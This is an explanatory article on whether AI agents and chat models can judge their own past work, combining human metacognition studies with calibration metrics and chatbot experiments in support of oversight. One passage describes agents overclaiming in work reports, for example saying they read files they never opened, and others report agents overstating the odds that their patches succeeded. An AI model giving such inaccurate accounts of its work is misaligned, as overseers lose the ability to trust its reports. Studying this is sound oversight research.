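# Can AI models judge their own past performance well enough to aid oversight?

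## What does it mean for a model to judge its own past work?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools, for example to open files, run commands and edit code. When it finishes a coding task, it typically reports that the bug is fixed. The overseer, meaning the person or system that set the task and answers for the result, must then accept the patch (the set of changes to the code) or check it. Checking takes up time that delegating was meant to save. One easy way to decide what to check is to ask the model how well it did.

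*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with such a case. A software engineer wants an agent to fix an error in an authentication service, and the agent's patch fails. The model had put the chance of success at 72% before any code was written and at 78% partway through the work. A reviewer running the same model read the finished patch, called it complete and correct, and gave 92%. Another reviewer, told to look for bugs, still gave 85%.

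People who oversee coding agents misjudge the result too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked through programming tasks with an agent and then rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. They missed a silent defect in 43 of the rated tasks, and on 34 of those they rated their confidence 4 or 5. An accurate answer from the model about its own work would therefore be useful. How accurate the answer is depends a good deal on what the overseer asks, when they ask it, and which copy of the model they ask.

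### Before and after, one task and many

Psychologists have long asked people such questions in studies of metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking), and most of the vocabulary comes from that work. A *prediction* is a judgement of one's own performance made before the task, and a *postdiction* is one made after the task but before any outside feedback. Tests that an agent writes and runs itself are part of its work, so a judgement that relies on them is still a postdiction, whereas results from the overseer's tests are outside feedback.

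*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gives a clear example of a prediction. The prompt contains a Python problem, an instruction not to solve it, and a warning that a later failure would have serious consequences. The model must reply with only a percentage, its likelihood of solving the problem correctly in a single attempt. *Metacognition and confidence* covers both predictions and judgements of past work. Participants took 15-question tests in biology, literature and mathematics. Before each test, they wrote down how many questions they expected to get right, and afterwards, without seeing their score, how many they thought they had got right.

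Those participants estimated a total, but a person or model can also judge one item at a time, and the two kinds of judgement can disagree. In *Probabilistic Mental Models*, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) gave 80 students 50 general-knowledge questions with two options each. The students stated their confidence after each answer, and after all 50 they estimated how many they had got right. Their confidence in single answers averaged 66.7%, but only 52.9% of the answers were correct. Their estimates of the total were only about one answer too low on average. This average somewhat understates their errors, because 44 students guessed too low and 35 too high, and errors in opposite directions cancel. On a different set of questions, which asked for the larger of two randomly drawn German cities, confidence in single answers matched accuracy almost exactly, while estimates of the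 total were roughly nine out of 50 too low.

Good judgement of totals does not imply good judgement of items, or the reverse. Otomo and Kawachi (2026), in *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, vary both the timing and the scope of confidence ratings in one experiment. Volunteers rate their confidence before or after looking for a visual target, for either a single trial or a run of five. Volunteers who give a rating beforehand cannot use the stimulus or their response, but when rating five upcoming trials they can still use what they learned from earlier trials about the difficulty of the task.

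For an agent, the item is usually a whole task and the total is the number of successes in a batch. An overseer deciding whether the agent is worth using can work with the total, but one choosing which patches to inspect needs a judgement of each item.

### Three things that go by the name of self-judgement

What a judgement is worth also depends on what the judge has in view. Kaddour and colleagues write the quantity they ask for as

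$$P(\mathrm{IS}) = P(\mathrm{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I})$$

where IS stands for "I succeed", $M$ is the model, $t$ the task, and $\mathcal{I}$ the information available at the moment of asking. Before the task, $\mathcal{I}$ holds the task description, perhaps a look at the existing code, and whatever the model has learned in training about how hard such tasks are. People are in much the same position. As *The role of math anxiety in U.S. adults’ ability to metacognitively monitor* explains, they judge beforehand from general information such as their perceived ability, and afterwards can add their experience of doing the task. Once the work exists, a model's $\mathcal{I}$ can take quite different forms, and the literature files three different things under self-judgement.

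**Looking back within the same session.** The agent judges its own work with the instructions, the transcript of each command and its output, and the finished product still in its context. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this. In one, the model produces the work and rates it within a single response. In the other, the model finishes the work, then rates it in response to a later message.

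The same session also contains internal signals, which are numbers the model computes but doesn't include in its written output. The best known are token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each candidate token a probability given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

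Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that confidence derived from such probabilities tends to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence models state in words. Researchers can read these probabilities from outside the model, but that doesn't establish whether the model can consult anything similar when it states a confidence figure. If it can, it has privileged access to facts that are not in the transcript.

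In a **fresh-context review**, a new session of the same model sees the work but has no memory of doing it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes the fresh reviewer as working from $P(\text{findings} \mid \text{artifact})$ and a reviewer in the original session as working from $P(\text{findings} \mid \text{artifact}, G)$, where $G$ is the transcript of the session that produced the work. Whoever sets up the review decides what else the reviewer sees. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tests one condition in which the fresh session receives the original request along with the work, and another in which it receives only the work. A reviewer without the request can notice that a function crashes, but has little way of telling that the user wanted a different function.

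The 92% in the authentication case came from a reviewer in a fresh context, which had the task description, the patch and the changed code, and not from the agent that wrote the patch. Such a figure is a postdiction only in that the same model did the work. Judgments made in a fresh context should be treated separately from those made in the original one, because framing alone can change the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation than when the identical answer appeared in the user's.

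A **work report** is an agent's account of what it did and achieved, and it need not contain any estimate of success. "I read all the files and found two problems" describes events, so the agent's record of tool calls can contradict it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, call such a contradicted statement an overclaim, for example when an agent says it read a file that it never opened. Their test doesn't measure the agent's intentions or the quality of its work. An agent can report every step truthfully and still deliver a broken patch. It can also skip half the files, claim a full review, and miss nothing because the skipped files had no defects. Confidence estimates need to be compared with outcomes and work reports with the transcript, and a good result on one comparison is weak evidence about the other.

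### Putting numbers on confidence

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that scoring a set of confidence estimates requires, for each task, a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$ (1 for success, 0 for failure). The confidence may come from token probabilities, a stated percentage, or behaviour such as hedging and refusing. An overseer mostly sees stated percentages and behaviour.

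*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence for each of a hundred tasks, about eighty of them succeed. *Discrimination*, which psychologists also call sensitivity or relative accuracy, is how well confidence separates successes from failures, whatever its average level. Someone can be good at one and poor at the other. *Calibration Research* (Bol and Hacker, 2012) gives the example of a student who expects to get 85% on a test and does, but who felt sure of the wrong answers and unsure of the right ones.

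The simplest measure is *overconfidence*, the mean stated confidence minus the *base rate*, which is the share of tasks that actually succeed:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Too much confidence on some tasks and too little on others can cancel here. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents most of that by sorting the tasks into $M$ bins of similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the number of tasks in it:

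$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the success rate in the bin and conf the mean confidence. The result shifts with the choice of bins, which researchers rarely justify. The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

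*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(p(\text{random success}) > p(\text{random failure})\bigr)$$

with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

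*Recalibration* means adjusting stated confidence with a formula fitted to tasks whose outcomes are known. Platt scaling, a common method, replaces each stated confidence $p$ with a value on an S-shaped curve, $p' = 1/(1+e^{-(ap+b)})$, choosing $a$ and $b$ to match the known outcomes as closely as possible. If $a$ is positive, the curve preserves the order of the confidence values, so AUROC, which depends only on that order, stays the same.

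### Two reporters, one hundred tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 35. Reporter A gives every task a 35% chance of having succeeded. Reporter B gives a 90% chance to each of the 35 successes and a 70% chance to each of the 65 failures.

| | Reporter A | Reporter B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 35% | 77% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | +0.42 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.49 |
| Brier score | 0.2275 | 0.322 |
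| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

All of A's confidence figures fall into one bin, where confidence and success rate agree, so its ECE is 0. B's fall into two. In the 90% bin every task succeeded, a gap of 0.10 across 35 tasks; in the 70% bin none did, a gap of 0.70 across 65 tasks. B's ECE is therefore 0.35 × 0.10 + 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.49. This exceeds its overconfidence of 0.42 because B is slightly underconfident about the successes, which lowers the overconfidence figure but adds to the ECE. AUROC compares every success with every failure, which gives 35 × 65 = 2,275 pairs. B ranks the success higher in every pair, while A gives both tasks the same confidence.

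A scores better on three of the measures, yet its answers give the overseer no information about any particular patch. Anyone who knows the base rate can get an ECE of zero by repeating it. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, uses a similar pair of imaginary models to argue that ECE can favour the less useful one. An overseer who has time to inspect 20 patches and starts with B's lowest figures finds 20 failures. An overseer using A has to pick at random and finds 13 on average. With 65 inspections, the overseer finds all 65 failures using B and about 42 using A.

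A also has the better Brier score, even though the score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 for both reporters. Resolution, the credit for telling tasks apart, is 0 for A and 0.2275 for B, the maximum possible. Reliability, the penalty for miscalibration, is 0 for A and 0.322 for B. B scores worse because its penalty for the level of its figures is larger than its credit for discrimination.

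Subtracting 42 points from each of B's figures is enough to remove its average overconfidence. Its 90% and 70% become 48% and 28%, and its Brier score falls to about 0.146, already well below A's. A formula that also stretches the scale can move 90% to nearly 100% and 70% to nearly 0%, which brings both ECE and Brier score close to zero. No formula can improve A's figures this way, because A gives 35% every time. Any formula would turn that into a single constant, and the best constant is 35%.

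All this assumes that the overseer has a record of past outcomes and that new tasks resemble the old ones. Without such a record, B is dangerous, because an overseer who took its percentages at face value and accepted everything rated 70% or higher would accept all 65 failures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment because it doesn't show whether the stated percentages match actual success rates. They are right about a user who sees only one answer and one percentage. But an overseer with hundreds of scored tasks can correct percentages that are too high or too low overall far more easily than percentages that don't rank successes above failures.

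Real reporters can overestimate their success as B does and be almost as bad as A at telling successes from failures. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex review patches for 100 software tasks in a fresh context. Its estimated chance of success averaged 73%, but the actual success rate was 35%. Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 but could not improve the AUROC, which was 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.70 that includes the 0.5 expected from chance.

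## Are people more accurate after a task than before it?

People usually judge their performance more accurately after a task than before it, which psychologists call the *postdiction superiority effect*. If models work the same way, an overseer will learn more by asking about a task afterward. The improvement in people is uneven, though. Postdictions, the judgments made after a task, generally separate successes from failures better than predictions do, but they can be just as overconfident, and some people estimate their score less accurately after a test than before it.

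### One answer at a time

Researchers have often studied predictions and postdictions in separate experiments with different tasks, which makes it hard to separate the effect of timing from the effect of the task. Siedlecka, Paulewicz and Wierzchoń (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, compared the two within one task. Volunteers had 20 seconds to work on each anagram, a scrambled Polish noun. A candidate solution then appeared for about a third of a second, and they pressed a key for yes or no to judge whether it was the solution. Half the candidates were wrong, and these were hard to reject because they differed from the real solution by only a letter or two, as TOASTER does from SENATOR. Participants also rated their confidence in their answer on a four-step scale from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident".

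The researchers randomly assigned each person to rate their confidence after responding, between seeing the candidate word and responding, or before seeing the candidate word. The main analysis covered 86 people, after excluding ten who got fewer than 60% right and one who never varied their rating.

They fitted a logistic regression to measure how closely confidence tracked accuracy. Its slope is the increase in the log-odds of a right answer for each step up the confidence scale, so a steeper slope means more informative ratings. The last two columns below give a typical participant's accuracy at the bottom and top of the scale, calculated from the fitted coefficients.

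| When people gave the rating | Slope | Accuracy when "guessing" | Accuracy when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| After responding | 0.63 | 53% | 88% |
| After seeing the candidate, before responding | 0.40 | 65% | 86% |
| Before seeing the candidate | 0.29 | 65% | 82% |

Each one-step increase in confidence multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.9 when people rated their confidence after answering, but only by 1.5 or 1.3 when they rated it beforehand. Much of the difference is at the bottom of the scale. People who said afterwards that they had guessed were right about half the time, which is chance level, while those who said in advance that they would be guessing did clearly better.

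The difference from people who had not yet seen the candidate is statistically strong (p = 0.003) but unsurprising, because they lacked information that everyone else had. The comparison with people who had seen the candidate but not yet responded is more interesting, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The p-value of 0.046 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. The regression also allows people to differ in accuracy but not in how well their confidence tracks it, which can make a difference between groups look more certain than it is. On the other hand, some of these people may have silently made up their minds before giving the rating. Their predictions would then have been partly retrospective, and the experiment would understate the effect.

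In *Metacognition about the past and future*, Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016) had each person judge their accuracy both before and after a task. Participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. One circle always held 50 dots. The researchers set the number of extra dots in the other separately for each person, aiming for 71% correct choices, and kept it fixed for all 200 trials. Participants stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%, after every choice. Before every fifth trial, they also predicted their chance of getting it right. They received no feedback during these trials. The analysis covered 39 people and excluded eight others who had barely varied their ratings.

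Participants earned money for stating what they really believed. When a person gave a probability $p$, the computer drew a random number between 0 and 1. If the number was below $p$, the person won a point for a right choice and lost one for a wrong choice. If it was above $p$, they played a lottery in which their chance of winning equalled the number drawn. For someone whose true chance of being right is $s$, the expected number of points is

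$$2ps - p^2 = s^2 - (p-s)^2$$

The expected score is highest when $p = s$, and overstating or understating one's confidence lowers it by the square of the gap between $p$ and $s$, just as in the Brier score. This gave people an incentive to report their true confidence, but a small one. A person with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.49 points by saying 70% and 0.45 by saying 90%, and at €0.15 a point the difference is less than a cent.

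The predictions showed no detectable discrimination, with an AUROC statistically indistinguishable from 0.5, while the postdictions' AUROC was significantly higher. Each person made only 40 predictions, which is few for estimating an AUROC, but a measure taken from research on forecasting gave the same result. People made their predictions before seeing the dots, and every trial was equally hard, so the best they could do was forecast their own average success rate every time. Someone who did this would be like Reporter A in the previous section.

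People didn't repeat a constant figure, however. Their predictions drifted with how confident they had felt on the last few trials. Fleming and colleagues could model this drift with a simple learning rule:

$$\hat{P}_{t+1} = \hat{P}_t + \alpha\,(R_t - \hat{P}_t)$$

Here $\hat{P}_t$ is the prediction for trial $t$, $R_t$ is the confidence the person reports after it, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which averaged 0.23. Someone who predicts 75% and then feels 95% sure of their choice predicts about 80% on the next trial. This rule fitted the data better than one that updated predictions from actual successes and failures. Because the true success rate stayed near 67%, these shifts could only make predictions worse. They are probably part of the reason postdictions were also better calibrated (p = 0.017).

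People overestimated their accuracy about as much after the task as before it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.11), although a sample of 39 could easily miss a modest one. People who were more overconfident in their predictions also tended to be more overconfident in their postdictions (correlation 0.43). The learning rule may explain why. If people base each prediction on how sure they felt on earlier trials, and never see the results, inflated confidence carries over from one judgement to the next. But people whose postdictions discriminated well were no more likely than others to make predictions that discriminated well.

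### Estimating a whole score

On a full test, people can lower their estimate of their score as they run into questions they can't answer, so average overconfidence can shrink more. In several studies, people estimated their score just before a test and again just after it.

*Metacognition and confidence* reports two studies, one of 40 high-school students and one of 46 undergraduates. Clark, Rivers and Overono (2025), in *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing*, had undergraduates read a geology chapter and answer 12 questions on it. *The role of math anxiety in U.S. adults’ ability to metacognitively monitor* covers 685 adults who solved 24 fraction problems online. Pilotti, El Alaoui and Waked (2024), in *Grade prediction in the middle east*, had 799 students at a Saudi university write their expected grade on both the first and last sheets of their final exam. The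 table gives the average percentages, which for the geology test include only students who answered the questions in their ordinary form.

| Participants | Predicted | Actual | Postdicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school students, three subjects | 62% | 43% | 48% |
| Undergraduates, three subjects | 51% | 40% | 36% |
| Undergraduates, geology, first experiment | 64% | 55% | 54% |
| Undergraduates, geology, second experiment | 64% | 62% | 56% |
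| Adults, fractions | 55% | 67% | 57% |
| Undergraduates, final exam | 85% | 72% | 78% |

In every group except the adults doing fractions, people gave lower estimates of their performance after the test than before it, on average. This drop made the estimates more accurate in groups that had started out much too optimistic. In the second geology experiment, the initial estimates were about right, and a similar drop left them about six points too low. Some of the improvement in these averages may therefore come from a general loss of confidence, which makes overconfident people more accurate whether or not they know any more about how the test went.

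Postdictions can be wrong by more than 20 percentage points. In *Testing before learning*, people who took a practice test before studying the material guessed after the final test that they had got 40% of it right, when they had got 63%. Those who took the practice test after studying guessed 45% and had got 66%. Without predictions to compare, we can't tell from these figures whether asking people earlier would have been better.

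The average error can also shrink without individual estimates becoming more accurate. In the first geology experiment, students' estimates were on average 9 points too high before the test and 1 point too low after it. But the errors became more spread out, and the published means and standard deviations imply that the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 23 points before the test and 24 after it. In the second experiment, the typical error was about 2.4 questions out of 12 both times.

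The fraction study has the opposite pattern. The average estimate barely moved and stayed well below the real score, but individual estimates improved. The mean absolute error fell from 5.7 problems to 4.2, and the correlation between estimated and actual scores rose from 0.54 to 0.76. The type of task may explain some of this difference. Working out 9/36 − 27/45 and typing in the result probably gives people more evidence that they are struggling than choosing from a list of options.

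*Metacognition and confidence* reports mixed results. The correlation between the undergraduates' estimated and actual scores rose from 0.01 before the task to 0.41 after it in biology, and from 0.12 to 0.38 in literature. In mathematics, the change from 0.47 to 0.35 was not significant. Students had also overestimated themselves most in mathematics beforehand, predicting 53% and scoring 28%.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether having to explain each answer would improve students' estimates. Students who knew they would have to write explanations made slightly pessimistic predictions, and their estimates did not change significantly after the test in either experiment. Expecting to explain their answers may have made them more realistic from the start, or it may equally have made them more cautious. Because they also scored higher, we can't tell which from the difference between estimate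 and score. The researchers warn against interpreting this result as better self-monitoring.

### What low scorers learn from an exam

An overseer cares most about failures, so it matters whether people who did badly correct their estimates afterwards. In the Saudi final exam, the students who failed corrected their estimates more than anyone else, but not nearly enough. They averaged 50%, but expected about 79% before the exam and about 67% afterwards, which would have been a pass. Students who scored 80% or more averaged 90%, and expected 90% beforehand and 86% afterwards.

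Strong and failing students' estimates of their own scores were thus 11 points apart before the exam and 19 points apart after it, while their real scores were 41 points apart. The later estimates distinguished the two groups better, but still showed less than half the true gap. The typical error fell from about 36 points to 26 among failing students, but rose from about 11 or 12 points to 13 among strong students.

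Sorting students by the score they are trying to estimate exaggerates how much low scorers overestimate themselves. Anyone who has an unusually bad day lands in the failing group and looks overconfident, even if their prediction was sensible. This distorts the estimates made before the exam more than the change from before to after, because the groups are the same both times. A student who noticed during the exam that it was going badly had still learned something about their score, whatever the reason it went badly.

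Failing students were also less confident in their estimates than strong students were, and their confidence fell further after the exam, from 2.05 to 1.59 on a scale from 0 to 4. Pilotti and colleagues take this as a sign of wishful thinking by students who are partly aware that they are in trouble. If so, also asking students how much they trust their estimates would recover some of the information the estimates leave out.

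Low scorers do not correct their estimates in every study. Pilotti, El Alaoui and Waked (2023), in *Battling Unawareness of One's Test Performance*, found the correction among 248 students who had practised on old exams with feedback, but they cite their own earlier study in which low scorers did not adjust at all.

Experience of past exams also seems to do little to improve students' next prediction. In *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester*, Karaca, Geraci and colleagues (2023) collected predictions before each of four exams in a psychology course. The lowest-scoring quarter of students overpredicted by 15 points on the first exam and 11 on the last in the online class, and by 21 and 13 in the in-person classes. These students could look up their grades between exams, but their confidence in their predictions stayed level all semester.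 The comparison with the postdictions from Saudi Arabia is loose because different students gave them. Still, it suggests that what people learn from doing a task is mostly about that task, and that an estimate of the next one can't replace that knowledge.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people judge their own knowledge. In one, the *direct-access* account, people can sense the strength of a memory even when they can't yet put it into words. In a similar theory about decisions, confidence is based on exactly the evidence that produced the choice. If either is right, a judgement made just before a response should be as accurate as one made just after, as long as the person has seen the same material both times.

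According to the *cue-utilization* account, people infer how they are doing from clues rather than reading it directly. They start with general clues, and doing the task adds specific ones, such as how quickly an answer came, how smoothly the work went, and whether anything felt like a mistake. Postdictions should therefore be more accurate than predictions, but only to the extent that these clues correlate with success.

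Speed is the best documented of these clues. In the dot experiment, people were more confident after fast responses than after slow ones. With speed held constant, they were also about four percentage points more confident after right choices than after wrong ones, so speed can't have been their only clue. Another clue is noticing a slip. Guzda, Siedlecka and Gruszka (2026), in *Cognitive Control and Metacognition*, studied partial errors, in which a person's muscles begin the wrong response but the person corrects it in time. People were more confident that they had made such a slip when the wrong movement was larger and took longer to correct. Both links were weaker when the task was more complex.

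The anagram experiment counts against the simplest form of direct access, because people who had already seen the candidate word still gave less informative ratings before responding than after. But it doesn't rule out the account. People who gave the rating after responding also gave it slightly later, and the brain keeps processing what it has seen while the hand is moving. Siedlecka and colleagues favour a two-stage theory in which evidence continues to build up after the choice. If they are right, the extra time may make the later ratings more informative as much as the act of answering does.

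Other researchers have tried to isolate the effect of acting on a decision. In *Confidence in action*, participants pressed a key for some decisions and held still for others. After a key press, their confidence predicted accuracy better and their reports of errors were more often right. They were also more confident overall, including about wrong decisions. *Response-Related Signals Increase Confidence But Not Metacognitive Performance* (Filevich, Koß and Faivre, 2020) also found an increase in confidence, but no improvement in how well people judged their own accuracy. Acting on a decision seems to make people more confident in it fairly reliably, but researchers still dispute whether it helps them judge if the decision was right.

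Some clues mislead people about how well they did. *Motor precision shapes information seeking in perceptual decisions* cites an experiment in which making a movement that took more effort raised people's confidence but didn't change their accuracy. An answer that comes easily can also seem right when it is wrong. Someone who adds 3/5 and 4/5 by adding the tops and the bottoms gets 7/10 quickly and sees no sign of a mistake. *The role of math anxiety in U.S. adults’ ability to metacognitively monitor* cites interviews with seventh-grade pupils in which confidence in answers based on this kind of whole-number thinking was around 79%. People make such errors because they lack knowledge that they would also need to notice them, so finishing the task doesn't reveal the mistake.

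### What a test on models has to separate

The advantage of judging afterwards looks larger when people knew little about the task beforehand. The people predicting their success at counting dots had seen nothing of the upcoming trial, so almost any information afterwards would have helped. Otomo and Kawachi note that psychologists have sometimes taken results like this to mean that prediction is inherently limited, when the experimental conditions may be the cause. A model that has the full task description when it predicts is more like the people who had already spent 20 seconds on the anagram, so finishing the task may improve its accuracy only a little. Researchers can measure this by asking the model to estimate its success when it has seen only the task description, again when it has seen the existing code, and again when it has finished the work.

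If clues from the process help, a model should get worse at telling its correct work from its mistakes when the record of the process is gone. The nearest equivalents of a person's slowness and noticed slips are failed commands, repeated attempts and long stretches of reasoning, all of which stay in the transcript. Token probabilities may provide similar clues inside the model. A review in a fresh context that shows only the product removes all of these clues, so comparing it with a judgement from the original session tests the explanation directly. The comparison needs care because the two judgements are also framed differently.

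The fraction example suggests dividing the failures as well. Some leave a visible trace, such as an error message or a test that never passed. Others come from a misunderstanding that produces clean, plausible work. Doing the task should make the first kind easier to recognize but help little with the second. An average over both would hide the second kind, which is where an overseer most needs a warning.

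Taking a test can lower people's confidence without giving them much information about how they did, so a fall in a model's average confidence is poor evidence that it gained any information from doing the work. One check is to subtract a constant from all of the model's predictions so that their mean matches that of its postdictions, and then compare the Brier scores. If the shifted predictions score as well, the postdictions offer no improvement beyond this simple correction.

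Fleming and colleagues raise the possibility that predicting success makes people try harder, which would make some predictions come true. Researchers can't rerun the same person without asking for a prediction, but they can copy a model's session before the task begins, ask only one copy for a prediction, and see whether asking changed the result.

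## Do chat models revise their estimates after answering?

Chat models revise their estimates after answering, but the chatbots of 2023 to early 2025 often revised them in the wrong direction. People usually lower the score they expect after finishing a test, but several chatbots raised theirs, in one case after getting almost every answer wrong. Models from 2026 mostly judge single answers slightly more accurately after giving them than before, though that evidence doesn't cover estimates of a whole score.

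Researchers were asking language models for both kinds of judgement before ChatGPT existed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that they would know the answer, called P(IK) for "I know". For a postdiction, they showed a model an answer it had proposed, asked whether it was true, and recorded the probability the model gave to "True", called P(True). Larger models did better on both, although P(IK) was often poorly calibrated on kinds of question that the training had not covered. Because the two measures came from different procedures, comparing them can't establish whether answering a question improves a model's judgement. Both were also internal signals rather than confidence stated in words.

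### Five tests of people and chatbots

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies between November 2023 and March 2025, using the best free version of each chatbot available at the time. Participants rated their confidence after every answer and, at the end, estimated how many they had got right. The researchers measured calibration as the absolute difference between each participant's estimated and actual totals, and discrimination as the AUROC of the confidence ratings for individual answers.

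The first two studies asked people and chatbots for forecasts. In one, 502 people, about 50 each week, predicted the winners of that week's American football games. ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard (later renamed Gemini) predicted the same games once a week, ChatGPT-3.5 for nine weeks and Bard for ten. In the other, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars, each with five nominees, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each did so 15 times.

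| Task | Participant | Correct | Estimated | Average miss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points | 0.55 |
| | Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points | 0.60 |
| Oscars, out of 9 | People | 3.65 | 4.29 | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| | ChatGPT-3.5 | 5.20 | 5.83 | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| | Gemini | 6.13 | 6.13 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

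The chatbots estimated how many of their predictions were correct at least as well as people did. ChatGPT's estimation errors were significantly smaller than people's for football, and Gemini's were significantly smaller for the Oscars. Gemini's average Oscar estimate was exactly right, but its confidence ratings hardly separated its correct picks from its wrong ones. ChatGPT's estimate was slightly too high, but its ratings separated them much better. These two studies can't show whether people or chatbots learned from doing the task, because participants gave no estimate beforehand and gave the later one before the games and the ceremony took place.

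In the other three studies, participants also predicted their total for the main round, after doing a few practice items and learning the correct answers. They then did the main round without feedback and estimated their total again.

In the drawing game, 164 people had 15 seconds to identify each of 20 quick sketches by an amateur artist. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times. The first quiz had 22 questions about whether a number was above or below a given figure, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). The second had 30 similar questions about athletes' grades, course ratings and bookstore prices at an unnamed American university. The answers to these weren't available online. Each quiz had 110 human participants and 100 runs by each of four chatbots.

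| Task | Participant | Predicted | Correct | Postdicted | Average miss, before and after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, out of 20 | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 | 2.95, 2.36 | 0.79 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 | 1.47, 3.67 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 | 9.10, 13.47 | 0.74 |
| General quiz, out of 22 | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 | 3.51, 3.72 | 0.50 |
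| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 | 3.39, 3.42 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 | 4.94, 6.65 | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 | 2.15, 1.44 | 0.65 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 | 2.50, 2.07 | 0.48 |
| University quiz, out of 30 | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 | 4.84, 4.28 | 0.52 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 | 6.39, 6.62 | 0.54 |
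| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 | 1.57, 3.58 | 0.58 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 | 1.08, 1.50 | 0.52 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 | 3.98, 3.64 | 0.54 |

After answering, people lowered their average estimate in all three tasks. The chatbots raised theirs in eight of ten comparisons, and only Haiku lowered its estimate. The chatbots' estimation errors grew significantly in six comparisons, shrank in three and stayed about the same in one.

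Even the three improvements may not mean that a model learned how well it had done. Sonnet raised its estimate by about one question in each quiz. That helped in the first, where its prediction had been two questions too low, and hurt in the second, where its prediction had been nearly right. Haiku's predictions were too high both times, so any modest drop would have helped. If every estimate in a group moves by the same amount, the average miss can't shrink by more than that amount, and no model's average miss shrank by more than its estimates moved.

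People's gain in the university quiz was only marginally significant (p = 0.07), and it also fits a general drop in confidence. In the general quiz, the same drop made their estimates worse. They ended up expecting fewer than 10 right out of 22, when guessing alone would give 11.

In the drawing game, people's average estimate fell by only 0.23 sketches, but their average error fell by 0.59, so something besides a general loss of confidence must have helped. The published averages, spreads and test statistics imply that the correlation between people's estimates and their scores rose from about 0.3 to a little under 0.4. ChatGPT's correlation shows no such rise, though 30 runs is a small sample for measuring this. In the two quizzes, neither people nor chatbots had a correlation clearly above zero, before or after. The evidence that people learn something from the task that chatbots miss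 therefore comes mainly from the drawing game, one of the three tests.

### Gemini and the sketches

The drawing game also produced the most extreme result. Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of the 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40. Its overestimate grew from about 9 sketches to 13.5.

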